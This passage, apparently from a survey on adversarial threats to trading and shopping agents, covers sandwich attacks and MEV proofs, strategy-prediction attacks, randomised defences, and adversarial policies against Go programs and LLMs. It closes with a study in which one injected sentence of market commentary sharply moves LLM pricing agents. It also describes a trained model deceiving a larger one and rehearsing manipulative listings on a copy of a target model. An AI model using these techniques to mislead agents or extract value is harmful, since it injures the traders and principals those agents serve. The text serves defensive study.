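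The defender proposes a guess function, which assigns each state a guess at the most the attacker could still earn from it. The proof must then show that some strategy earns the guessed amount from the starting state, and that no single move earns more than the amount by which it lowers the guess. Since the guess never goes below zero, the attacker's total earnings cannot exceed the starting guess, however many moves it makes.

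For the swap with a 1% limit, a guess that works is the exchange's value above $200,000, plus $1,000 while the agent's swap is pending. When the product of the reserves is fixed, their value at outside prices is lowest when they are equal, at $200,000, so the guess is never negative. Whenever the attacker trades, it gains exactly what the exchange loses, so the guess falls by the attacker's gain. When the agent's swap runs, the attacker earns nothing. The agent pays in $10,000 and takes out at least $9,000, so the exchange gains at most $1,000. The guess does not rise, because the $1,000 for the pending swap is removed at the same time. The guess starts at $1,000, so no sequence of trades can earn the attacker more, and the strategy above earns that much.

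The general case is harder because the best strategy depends on the reserves, the outside prices, and the direction, size and limit of the pending trade. In one of the paper's examples, the exchange's price already differs from outside prices, and the attacker can gain at most 9, with 6 coming from ordinary arbitrage and 3 from the victim. The Lean code runs to about 7,000 lines and includes what Bartoletti and colleagues call the first machine-checked proof that sandwich attacks extract the maximum. The proof covers a simplified exchange and an attacker with unlimited credit. Real exchanges round amounts and charge fees, so a proof for one would need a new guess function, even if the method stayed the same.

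### When one contract reads another's price

In the betting example, the attacker profits from one contract by manipulating another. A definition of MEV based on the attacker's gain can capture this profit, but it does not show which contract is at fault. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, from June 2026, therefore measures the contracts' losses and restricts which contracts the attackers may call. MEV_D(S, C) is the largest loss that attackers can cause to the contracts in C by calling only contracts in D.

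A newly deployed contract is safe in its surroundings if attackers who can call every contract on the ledger can do it no more damage than attackers who can call only the new one. The paper calls this property MEV non-interference. Babel and colleagues had earlier judged a new contract by whether it raises the MEV of the whole ledger. By that standard, a contract that gives tokens away to anyone would be insecure, even though it works as intended. A new contract that attackers can empty could also count as secure, provided that emptying it destroys an equally large opportunity to extract value elsewhere.

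One of the examples is an option that pays 10 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) if the price of a token T reaches 2 ETH. The option reads the price from an automated market maker that holds 600 ETH and 600 T, where T currently costs 1 ETH. An attacker with 301 ETH proceeds as follows:

1. It buys the option for 1 ETH.
2. It swaps 300 ETH for 200 T. The exchange now holds 900 ETH and 400 T, which puts the price at 2.25 ETH.
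3. It exercises the option and collects 10 ETH.
4. It swaps the 200 T back for 300 ETH.

The attacker finishes with 310 ETH, a gain of 9, and the option contract has lost 10. (The paper's trace ends with 320 ETH, which does not match its payout of 10.) An attacker that could call only the option contract could take nothing, so the composition fails the test.

An attacker needs about 249 ETH to reach the strike price. One with less could use a flash loan, so the paper defines a second version of the property for attackers with unlimited wealth. A typical exchange fee of 0.3% would reduce the profit by about 1.5 ETH, and on an exchange roughly six times as deep, the fee would eliminate the profit. The loss-based measure would still be 10 ETH, because a saboteur might accept the cost.

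The option passes both versions if it reads a price that only a trusted owner can set. More generally, a contract is safe against wealthy attackers if they cannot change the data it reads by acting on other contracts. This condition is realistic for a contract that calls two or three others, but an agent that reads prices and product pages from the open web will rarely meet it.

A contract can also pass the test without protecting the agent's own swap. A router, which forwards trades to whichever exchange offers the better rate, passes automatically because it holds no tokens between trades and so has none to lose. An agent that trades through the router can still suffer a sandwich attack. The framework misses this because it measures losses to contracts rather than to their users, and because its attackers build transactions from their own knowledge and have no queue of other people's trades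 to exploit.

### Competition for the same gain

Many traders, known as searchers, watch the same queue and compete for these opportunities. The party that orders their transactions is the sequencer. Mazorra and colleagues model the competition as a game built around an ordering mechanism, a rule that takes a set of transactions and returns some of them in order. The best strategy depends on the rule. For example, if the order depends partly on chance, searchers can gain by sending many copies of the same transaction.

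Those copies take up block space that other people need. To compare ordering mechanisms by how much space they waste, Mazorra and colleagues use a ratio from game theory called the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. They call this ratio the price of MEV when the cost is wasted block space.

Suppose ten identical searchers compete for the $909 available for rebalancing the exchange after our agent's swap. Each copy of the transaction costs $0.10 to send and has the same chance of running first, so a searcher who spends s while the others spend t in total wins with probability s / (s + t). At equilibrium, each searcher spends about $82. Together they send around 8,200 transactions when one would be enough, so the price of MEV is about 8,200.

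An auction can avoid this waste. Flashbots, a company that organises MEV trading on Ethereum, runs one in which searchers submit sealed bids for bundles, short sequences of transactions that must run together. The winner pays what it bid, and bundles that conflict with the winning one stay out of the block. Choosing the most profitable set of bundles is NP-hard, so the auction relies on an approximation. Failed copies no longer take up space in the block, but the ten searchers will still bid most of the $909. That money goes to the sequencer, and the agent whose trade created the opportunity gets none of it.

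The auction also depends on trust in the sequencer, which could read the winning bundle, copy the strategy and keep the whole profit. Mazorra and colleagues assume that sequencers follow their announced ordering rule, but mention reports from 2022 that some had begun to deviate from it.

### Hiding the trade or selling what follows it

With private routing, the agent sends its swap directly to a sequencer or to a relay that promises not to publish it. In the formal model, this removes the swap from X, so searchers can no longer deduce anything from it or earn the $91 from front-running. Once the swap has run, everyone can see that the exchange is out of balance, and the $909 is again available through ordinary arbitrage.

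The relay's operator still sees the swap. If the operator is dishonest or shares the order with a searcher, the agent faces the same attacks as in the public queue, but from a smaller group of attackers. The agent should therefore keep its slippage limit, which caps the loss at $91 whoever the attacker is. Private orders also break one of Bartoletti and Zunino's axioms. If an agent sends the same order to two relays, both can produce transactions that the public cannot, even though the relays share no members. Bartoletti and Zunino suggest representing each participant by the set of secrets it knows, which would remove the problem.

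An order-flow auction is meant to return the $909 to the agent. It sells searchers the right to trade immediately after the agent's swap and refunds some or all of the winning bid to the agent. With ten searchers who all know the value, bids should come close to $909, enough to recover most of the agent's cost of trading on a small exchange. This works only if the searchers cannot also trade before the swap, so the auction has to withhold enough detail to prevent front-running while revealing enough for searchers to estimate a bid. An agent should compare such services by what it receives after the refund, because a relay that keeps the proceeds may protect against sandwiches just as well and still cost the agent $909 more.

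Both remedies concentrate power. Bartoletti and Zunino report that private relay networks already supply most proposed blocks on Ethereum. The networks have lowered transaction fees for users, but they make the ledger less transparent and less decentralised.

### How common sandwich attacks are

Bartoletti and Zunino report that MEV attacks have taken more than $1.2 billion in total, citing a Flashbots dashboard they consulted in October 2024. This total includes attacks on lending contracts, so it does not measure how much traders lose to sandwiching alone. Gogol and colleagues describe sandwiching as endemic and profitable on Ethereum's main ledger, and attribute this to the ledger's public queue, large trades and market for bundles.

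Rollups are separate ledgers that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. Most have a single sequencer and keep their queues private. Gogol and colleagues examined five rollups (Arbitrum, Base, Optimism, Unichain and ZKsync) from January to September 2025. They searched for cases where the same party traded on an exchange before and after someone else in the same block, first in the same direction as the other trader and then in the opposite direction. They found about 54,500 such patterns, 93% of them on Base. An earlier study by Torres and colleagues had also found sandwich-like patterns on rollups.

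Gogol and colleagues conclude that about 95% of the patterns are not sandwich attacks and that the typical pattern would have lost money. The best evidence is the size of the trades. A sandwich attacker sells back what it bought, so its two trades should be about equal, but they were within 10% of each other in only 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the rollup. The bots also seem to have had other purposes, since the median bot on Base produced 14 patterns in nine months while sending about 6,300 transactions a day. One bot is harder to rule out as a sandwich attacker, because it produced 11,614 patterns, nearly a quarter of the total on Base.

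The evidence about profit is weaker, because it comes from a formula that appears to be wrong. The formula implies that the best front-run is half the size of the victim's trade, since it charges attackers for moving the price against themselves. But on an exchange without fees, someone who buys and then sells back with nobody in between recovers exactly what they paid, so this charge should be zero. In our example, a front-run of 50 B earns 9.71 B and one of 100 B earns 18.03 B. The median losses in the study, between $0.44 and $2.23, are about 0.1% of the median first trade on each rollup. Two exchange fees of 0.05% would cost the same, so the reported losses mostly show that the formula put the attacker's income near zero. It would be fair to conclude that sustained sandwiching on these rollups is unlikely, but not that it would be unprofitable. (Two of the four authors also work for Zircuit,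 which operates a rollup of its own.)

Even an attacker who knew about a trade would have difficulty placing one trade before it and another after it, because rollups lack a market for bundles. Gogol and colleagues estimate a 5% to 20% chance of getting all three transactions into one block in the right order, based on typical delays and block times rather than observed attempts. At those odds, they estimate that an attack is profitable only if the victim trades more than $1,500 to $3,000, and most trades in their data were smaller.

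Our agent's $10,000 swap is well above that threshold. With a 1% limit, a successful sandwich earns $110, so an attempt with a 5% to 20% chance of success earns $5.50 to $22 on average, against transaction costs of less than a dollar. The main protection for a trade of this size on a rollup is that attackers cannot see it before it executes. Gogol and colleagues likewise expect that sandwiching could appear on rollups if they adopt public queues or attract larger trades.

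### What makes the calculation possible

These results are exact because ledgers have three properties. The transition rule is public code. Gains and losses are in tokens that anyone can count and whose prices hardly move within one block. Finally, the attacker's moves can be enumerated because each is a call to a known function, signed with a key the attacker holds. There may be infinitely many sequences of moves, but they can be grouped into a manageable number of cases for a proof.

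Each property weakens as the analysis moves beyond one block. Bartoletti and Zunino note that over longer periods prices change and published secrets become common knowledge. An analyst would also need to know which transactions honest users will send next, because assuming they might send anything would greatly exaggerate the attacker's opportunities.

Within the block, the model takes the victim's transaction as an input. The set X already contains a sale of 100 B with a 1% limit, and the formulas don't explain why the agent chose that amount, limit or moment. The model therefore excludes attackers who can predict the swap before the agent submits it, and attackers who use text to persuade the agent to accept a looser limit. If the agent accepts 5% instead of 1%, the attacker earns 5.47 B from the sandwich rather than 1.10 B, even though every theorem about the exchange still holds.

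## Attackers who learn the agent's strategy and exploit it

An attacker can read the agent's swap in a public queue. When the queue is private, or the agent hasn't sent anything yet, the attacker has to work out the trade another way, such as by learning the rule that produces it. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, September 2026) models this for an agent that buys a token on one ledger and sells it on another where the price is higher.

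### Predicting the next trade

Ye and colleagues model an agent that checks prices at a fixed interval, trades whenever the price gap between two ledgers exceeds a threshold, and computes the size of the trade from a formula. The attacker sees a history of the agent's trades, with the time, size, source ledger and destination ledger of each. The attacker's prediction accuracy, A(t), is the probability that after t trades it correctly predicts the next trade's source ledger and approximate time. Ye and colleagues claim that A(t) approaches 1 for a fully deterministic agent.

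This agent is a threshold rule. Ye and colleagues call it an AI agent, but they ran no language model, so their results apply to automated trading in general.

The agent in their simulation trades about every ten periods, and a protection setting φ, from 0 to 1, adds noise to its timing, size and route. The attacker looks at the last 20 trades. It guesses that the next interval will equal the median of the past ones and that the next route will be the most common one. It achieved the following accuracy, averaged over 30 trials at each setting:

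| Protection φ | Timing right | Route right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 31.6% | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The first row follows from the set-up, since when all the intervals are identical, their median always equals the next one. Ye and colleagues conclude that moderate noise, with φ between 0.4 and 0.6, cuts the agent's exposure by more than half. Accuracy falls by 46% at 0.4 and 71% at 0.6, so the reduction passes half somewhere in between. But accuracy measures correct guesses rather than money lost, and the simulated attacker never changes its method in response to the noise. Their formula also overstates the attacker's profit, because it assumes that the attacker buys everything at the starting price and sells everything at the highest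 one. In the earlier sandwich example, it would give a profit of 40 B instead of the actual 18 B.

Ye and colleagues measured price gaps using 23,000 swaps between ether and a dollar-backed token on Uniswap, an automated exchange. They collected 3,000 swaps on Ethereum and 10,000 each on Arbitrum and Base, over five days in February and March 2026. The gaps averaged 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum and 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base. They did not identify which swaps came from agents or whether anyone attacked them, so the data can't be used to estimate agents' losses.

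The small gaps suggest that a careful arbitrage agent is a poor target. A gap of 0.013% on $10,000 is worth $1.30. An agent trading for that profit needs a slippage limit of about 0.01%, because a looser one could turn the trade into a loss. At that limit, a sandwich earns the attacker about a dollar. An attacker gains more from predicting an agent like ours, whose principal wants the tokens for reasons other than arbitrage and accepts a 1% limit.

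### When a fixed rule becomes predictable

A deterministic agent can still be unpredictable. Suppose it computes its trading time each day by encrypting the date with a secret key. The same date and key always produce the same time, but an observer without the key can predict that time no better than chance, however many trades it has seen. A(t) therefore approaches 1 only if conditions beyond determinism hold.

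The attacker has to observe the inputs to the agent's rule. This is easy for a price threshold, because prices are public. It is harder for the size formula, which uses the agent's own price forecasts and a risk setting chosen by its developer. Our swap agent trades when its principal asks it to, so an attacker can't read the next request from the record of past trades.

The attacker also has to know which trades belong to the same agent. This is easy if the agent keeps using one address, as large traders seem to do. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (Öz, Mazorra and colleagues, 2025) found 242,535 arbitrage trades between ledgers from September 2023 to August 2024, and five addresses made more than half of them.

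Finally, the attacker needs a limited class of strategies to search. In a simple method from learning theory, the attacker lists every rule the agent might be following, predicts the action that most of the remaining rules would produce, and crosses out each rule that turns out wrong. Every mistaken prediction removes at least half the remaining rules, so if the list starts with N rules and includes the true one, the attacker makes at most log₂N mistakes. With 1,000 possible thresholds and 60 possible checking intervals, there are 60,000 rules, and the attacker will be wrong at most 15 times about whether the agent trades.

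The list could be much longer for a language-model agent. If the agent's decision could depend in any way on 40 yes-or-no facts in its context, there are 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ possible rules. The bound is then 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) mistakes, one for each combination of facts. Any actual model follows only a tiny fraction of these rules, but a trade history doesn't show which ones.

Most language-model agents aren't deterministic; Alqithami notes that their outputs vary between runs on identical inputs. Ye and colleagues' route-finding algorithm isn't deterministic either. In their simulation with 12 routes, it picks a route at random a tenth of the time, so even an attacker who knew the whole algorithm could predict the route at most 91% of the time.

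### Noise in timing and size

Ye and colleagues recommend that agents randomly shift the timing of each trade and vary its size around the best size. By their formula, varying the size with a standard deviation of 20% of the trade reduces the trade's value to the agent, before fixed costs, by only 4%.

However, varying the trade size also protects the agent very little. Suppose the agent sells either 80 or 120 B at random on the exchange from the earlier example, instead of always selling 100 B, and keeps its 1% limit. An attacker that knows only these odds can front-run with 5.23 B and earn 1.09 B on average, compared with 1.10 B when it knows the exact size. The gain from a sandwich is almost proportional to the size of the trade, so varying the size without lowering its average barely changes the attacker's average gain.

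Random timing helps more, provided the queue is private. Gogol and colleagues assume that rollups process transactions in batches of 300 to 800 milliseconds. To get both of its trades into the same batch as the agent's swap, an attacker must predict when the swap will happen to within a fraction of a second. If the agent picks a moment at random within ten seconds, the attacker has a 5% chance of guessing the right half-second. The attacker could instead buy early and wait, but it would risk losing money on price changes and other people's trades. In a public queue, random timing doesn't help, because the attacker can wait for the swap to appear.

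Sending transactions privately does not stop these attacks entirely. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on privately sent Ethereum transactions in November and December 2024, which cost victims about $409,000. Of these attacks, 28 hit the same address. Attackers may have learned to watch such addresses, but frequent trading with loose slippage limits would also produce repeat victims. There is no evidence that the victims were AI agents.

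### Trades that a bridge announces

A bridge moves tokens from one ledger to another. When an agent buys a token on one ledger and sends it across, everyone can see the transfer before the token arrives. An attacker can infer that the agent is about to sell on the second ledger, sell there first, and buy back at a lower price afterwards. Ye and colleagues call this predictive front-running.

Öz and colleagues report that arbitrage through a bridge takes a median of 242 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for inventory-based arbitrage, in which the trader already holds tokens on both ledgers. Holding inventory gives an attacker less time to act and removes the transfer that would reveal the second trade in advance. About two-thirds of the arbitrage trades in their data used inventory, although this ties up capital and exposes the trader to price changes on both ledgers.

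*The Walls Have Ears* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) examines bridges that move tokens between ledgers and swap them on arrival. Some publish the swap's details on the source ledger in advance, including the exchange, direction, amount and the least the user will accept. An attacker can exploit these details if the swap runs on a public exchange and the delay before it leaves time for at least one trade. In the study, 95% of transfers finished within 100 seconds on one bridge and within 35 seconds on the other. Private queues on the destination ledger don't help, because the details have already leaked. About 80% of the 1,461 suspected attacks on swaps arriving on Ethereum involved swaps sent by a private route.

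In 4.8 million transfers from late 2022 to April 2026, Li and colleagues found 19,390 suspected attacks with a combined profit of $558,069. (Ye and colleagues cite the same work for $5.27 million in two months, but the revised version gives the much smaller figure for more than three years.)

Even the smaller figure may be too high. The search flagged any party that traded in the victim's direction during the delay and reversed a similar amount afterwards, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some matches could be coincidental. Profit rates were spread roughly evenly around zero, and the first trade tended to fall near the middle of the delay. Unrelated trades would produce the same pattern, although Li and colleagues suggest that attackers wait to reduce their risk. Gogol and colleagues rejected about 95% of the similar patterns they found within single blocks on rollups.

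Choosing the exchange and route only once the transfer arrives is a fix that Li and colleagues call simple and effective. The public message then reveals which tokens the user wants to swap, but not where. This would help less for a token that trades mostly on one exchange, since the attacker could guess the exchange. Encrypting the message would hide everything, but a trusted group would have to decrypt it.

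### Committing to a random mixture

A defender can choose the probabilities of its actions by anticipating the attacker's response, instead of adding noise to a fixed plan. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender cannot protect all its targets, so it first commits to a probability of protecting each one. The attacker, who knows these probabilities, then picks a target.

Suppose an agent makes two purchases a day for a small shop, a $200 pair of headphones and a $100 charger, from two unfamiliar sellers. It has time to check only one of them. A thief who has studied the agent can pose as either seller for $10. A check always exposes the thief, and a successful theft costs the shop somewhat more than the price because it also goes without the goods. Each cell shows the shop's loss first and then the thief's net gain, with invented figures:

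| The agent checks | Thief poses as the headphone seller | Thief poses as the charger seller |
|---|---|---|
| The headphone seller | $0, −$10 | $120, $90 |
| The charger seller | $250, $190 | $0, −$10 |

If the agent always checks the headphone seller, the thief targets the charger and the shop loses $120. If it always checks the charger seller, the thief targets the headphones and the shop loses $250. Suppose instead that the agent checks the headphone seller with probability c and the charger seller otherwise. The thief's expected profit is 200(1 − c) − 10 dollars from the headphones and 100c − 10 dollars from the charger, and these are equal when c is two-thirds. If c is slightly higher, the thief prefers the charger and succeeds about two-thirds of the time, which costs the shop about $80 on average. Randomising therefore saves about $40 compared with the best fixed choice, without any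 extra checks.

Randomising can protect the agent even if the thief knows the odds, as long as the thief can't see each day's draw. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) distinguishes observing a mixed strategy from observing the action it produces on a given occasion. A thief who could see each day's draw would always pose as the unchecked seller, and the shop would lose $163 on average, more than if the agent had never randomised. A bridge that publishes the details of a swap reveals the draw in the same way, so choosing the route at random beforehand doesn't protect the agent.

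The agent can use the same strategy whether or not the thief has been watching. If neither side can observe the other, the Nash equilibrium also has the agent check the headphone seller two-thirds of the time, with an average loss of $81. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a natural restriction on the game, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The paper names two programs built on Stackelberg games, one at Los Angeles airport and one at the US Federal Air Marshal Service. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the defender's best commitment is also its minimax strategy, which minimises its worst-case loss. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes commitment as a generalisation of minimax analysis.

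In the 2014 paper's experiments, the two strategies no longer matched when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as online thieves often can. If our thief can pose as both sellers for $10 each, the two-thirds mixture costs the shop $163. The agent should now check the headphone seller slightly more than 95% of the time. This makes stealing the headphones unprofitable and reduces the average loss to $114, only $6 less than with the best fixed choice.

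### Opponents trained against a fixed target

The game in the shop example has only four outcomes, so anyone can work out the best odds. The designers of a complex agent cannot check every situation it might face, and an attacker can search for one that it handles badly. An adversarial policy is a strategy that an attacker trains by trial and error against a fixed opponent, using only legal moves. Because the opponent is fixed, the attacker faces the one-player planning problem that McMahan and colleagues found easier than defence.

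The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attackers won by leading KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. They mainly did this by getting it to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe. The same attack worked on other strong programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

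Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training each side against the other's latest version. New attackers beat both defences with much less computing than the defenders had used:

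| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on examples of the attack | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another variant | 81% | under 5% |

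The win rates depend on how far ahead the defender searches. Against very deep search, the third attacker in the table won 42% of its games instead of 90%. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program learns by playing copies of itself and so rarely meets moves it would not make. They chose Go because it has few legal moves and its programs are far stronger than people, which should favour the defender. These results date from 2022 to 2024, so they are evidence of how such defences fail but may not reflect how KataGo plays today.

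More recently, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. In each round of their game, two players split a pile of coins. Each receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange one message each and then claim their coins. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-OSS-120B was running with low reasoning effort, so more careful reasoning might have caught the lie. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

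Piche and colleagues also trained an agent that cooperates with cooperative players and retaliates against greedy ones. Against greedy opponents, it earned 26.2 per round to their 30.0, while agents that always cooperated earned 17.5 to their 50.6. A new attacker trained specifically against the retaliating agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned more. The training is not yet reliable, since two of eight runs produced greedy agents and the method failed on a model from another family.

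This defence needs repeated dealings in which both sides can benefit, so it isn't available in Go, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Retaliation also wouldn't deter a thief who sells once under a new name.

Other training methods for language-model agents use opponents that do not adapt. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect their principal's interests against another model that stays fixed during training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a trained buyer against sellers instructed to use tactics such as begging or hurling insults. Against the insulting sellers, the trained buyer gained more than three times as much as the best untrained model. These results are useful, but KataGo also withstood the attack it had trained on, so a stronger test would train a new seller against the finished buyer.

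An agent that keeps learning can still be exploited. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one model plays another that updates itself after every episode. The first model updates only after it has seen several of these changes, so it learns how its own play alters the opponent. Piche and colleagues cite work of this kind as evidence that a model can steer a learning opponent into an exploitable position.

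### Rehearsing on the target's own model

Tseng and colleagues gave their attackers what they call grey-box access. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal numbers. An attacker can get similar access to a shopping agent's language model by renting or downloading it, but still lacks the principal's instructions, the user's request and the agent's memory.

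An attacker with a copy of the model can learn the agent's strategy much more easily, because the copy shows which action follows from each context. If the model always gives the same output for the same context, and the attacker has a million candidate sets of instructions, the earlier method identifies the agent's behaviour with at most 19 mistakes instead of a trillion. This assumes that the true instructions are among the candidates and that the attacker can see the rest of the context. If the outputs vary, the attacker can still estimate the probability of each action by running the copy many times on the same context.

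Trials on the copy are also cheap. If a query costs a tenth of a cent, the hostile headphone seller's $500 budget pays for half a million queries, none of which the marketplace sees. The seller could try 1,000 versions of its listing 50 times each. It would then need to retest the best version, because even if every version really worked 5% of the time, the best of the thousand would probably appear to work at least 16% of the time. That retest would also be cheap. The marketplace cannot count on noticing failed attempts, because the first listing it sees may already work.

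An attack that works on a copy of the agent may fail on the real one if their instructions differ. Wang and colleagues' attack transferred between Go programs, which suggests that the copy doesn't have to be exact, though those programs all played the same game by the same rules.

A defence that depends on keeping an agent's instructions secret fails if they leak. The shop's agent avoids this problem, because the $80 figure holds even if the thief knows its full strategy. Even an exact copy of the agent would not help a thief who can pose as only one seller, as long as the day's draw stays secret. The agent should make that draw with a secure random number generator in ordinary code, since a language model may not follow the odds it is given.

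## Misleading an agent without giving it instructions

A seller who has studied the headphone agent can write a listing that steers it to the wrong pair without ordering it to do anything. (The next section covers hidden commands, which are a separate attack.) Some of the agent's response to such a listing may be sensible, because listings contain information. To find the part that is a weakness, we need to know how a rational reader would respond to the same text.

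### How far a rational reader can be moved

The usual model of a rational reader is Bayesian. The reader starts with a prior, which is a probability for each thing that might be true. After each message, it uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities into a posterior, taking into account how likely the sender was to send that message in each case.

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk covers messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check. Suppose a pair of headphones is worth between $0 and $200 to the user, with every value equally likely, and the agent offers whatever it expects the pair to be worth. The seller knows the true value and wants an offer $20 above it, but no higher, because buyers who overpay too much return the goods. The seller can't credibly state the exact value, since it would always be tempted to add a little. At most, it can credibly say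 whether the pair is worth more or less than $60, and the agent then offers $130 or $30. A seller whose pair is worth exactly $60 wants an offer of $80, which is equally far from $30 and $130, so no seller gains by lying.

If the seller wants an offer at least $50 too high, or only wants the sale, a Bayesian agent learns nothing from what the seller writes, because every such seller would use whatever words sell best.

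A sender can do better by committing in advance to a way of producing evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow called this Bayesian persuasion in 2011 and illustrated it with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises that to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates three in seven innocent ones. It produces incriminating evidence 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, and half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

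The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. But the prosecutor cannot get beyond 60%, because the judge's average posterior must equal the prior:

Σ P(m) · P(guilty | m) = P(guilty)

The sum runs over all possible messages m. Each conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5, and the posteriors must average 0.3, so at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases can end in conviction. In general, if the prior is p and the receiver acts only when its posterior is at least t, no sender can make it act more than p/t of the time. Suppose three in ten unknown headphone brands suit the user, and the agent buys only when it believes a brand has at least a 50% chance of being suitable. Even a seller with its own testing laboratory can then persuade the agent to buy at most 60% of the time.

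Persuasion also doesn't harm the judge on average. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone and be wrong 30% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts all the guilty and some of the innocent, and is still wrong 30% of the time. A Bayesian making a single decision can always ignore a message, so receiving one never lowers its expected payoff.

These limits assume that the receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages. An agent that believes a seller's reviews are honest, when the seller has bought them, can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still lose money on every purchase. If an agent exceeds the limit, it may be wrong about how the sender chooses messages, or it may not be following Bayes' rule. These two causes are easiest to tell apart when the text carries no information, because the posterior then equals the prior whatever the text is, and the agent's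 choice should not change.

### False orders that cost something to place

Sending a message costs nothing, but some misleading signals put the sender's money at risk. On many exchanges, traders post limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a given amount at a given price. The list of these offers is the order book. A large buy order suggests that the price will rise. Spoofing means posting such an order to give that impression while intending to cancel it.

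A small model shows how much a spoofer can gain from Bayesian traders. Suppose a token will be worth $101 or $99 with equal odds. A genuine large buy order appears 60% of the time if the token is heading for $101, and 20% of the time if it is heading for $99. When none appears, a spoofer posts a fake one with probability s. Traders who see a large order value the token at

99 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.4s) / (0.8 + 1.2s)

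dollars, and those who see none value it at $99.67. If nobody spoofs, a large order raises the price to $100.50. If traders know that spoofers fill a quarter of the gaps, it raises the price only to $100.27. The average price across all cases is $100 either way, as the Bayesian limit requires. Buyers break even on average, because they lose 61 cents a token when the order is fake and gain 23 cents when it is real, and real orders are more common. The losers are honest sellers, who now get $100.27 after a real order instead of $100.50.

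The spoofer risks having someone accept the fake offer before it can cancel. Suppose it has 1,000 tokens to sell and would lose $2,000 if its fake order were filled. Against traders who expect one gap in four to be spoofed, it gains $606, so spoofing is profitable if the chance of a fill is below 30%. An exchange could raise that chance by making every order stay open for a minimum time. If the chance rose to 36%, some spoofers would give up, traders would trust large orders more, and spoofing would settle at about one gap in ten. Spoofing would stop altogether only above 42%, where it loses money even against traders who suspect nothing.

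Our swap agent's exchange has no order book, so sending a false signal there usually requires making a real trade and paying its fees. But a trader can send a large swap to the public queue and replace it before it runs, which misleads any agent that reads the queue for signs of demand.

### One sentence in a market report

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, test what happens when a rival edits the market data that a pricing agent reads. Their agent is a function

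pᵢᵗ = f(sᵢ, hᵢᵗ⁻¹, mᵢᵗ)

where p is the price that firm i sets in round t, s is the firm's instructions and production cost, h is the recent history of prices and profits, and m is any other market information. The attacker can edit the market data but not the instructions or the model, and it may not add commands. It can make three kinds of edit. It can change the number format, so that a rival's price of 1.47 appears as "147 cents" or in words. It can reorder the firms in the price history. Or it can insert a sentence of commentary, such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

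The agents compete in a Bertrand market, in which firms set prices and customers then choose. Each unit costs $1 to make, and firm i's share of potential customers is

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. With two firms, the Nash equilibrium price is $1.47, and each firm earns 22.3 cents a round per potential customer. If the firms acted as a single monopolist, they would charge $1.92 and earn 33.7 cents each. Lee and Park's profit index Δ is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Lee and Park average Δ over all firms in the last 50 of 300 rounds, and define an attack's impact as the absolute change in Δ.

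The "stagnating" sentence had the largest effects. The table converts the index back into average profit per firm in the two-firm market:

| Model | Profit without the sentence | Profit with it | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 20.6¢ | −21.7¢ | 3.69 |
| Llama-8B | 8.7¢ | −23.0¢ | 2.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0¢ | −21.0¢ | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.1¢ | 0.0¢ | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3¢ | 0.8¢ | 2.49 |
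| Llama-70B | 22.9¢ | 1.3¢ | 1.88 |
| Qwen-14B | 16.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5¢ | 17.6¢ | 1.13 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3¢ | −6.0¢ | 0.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 5.7¢ | 0.6¢ | 0.45 |
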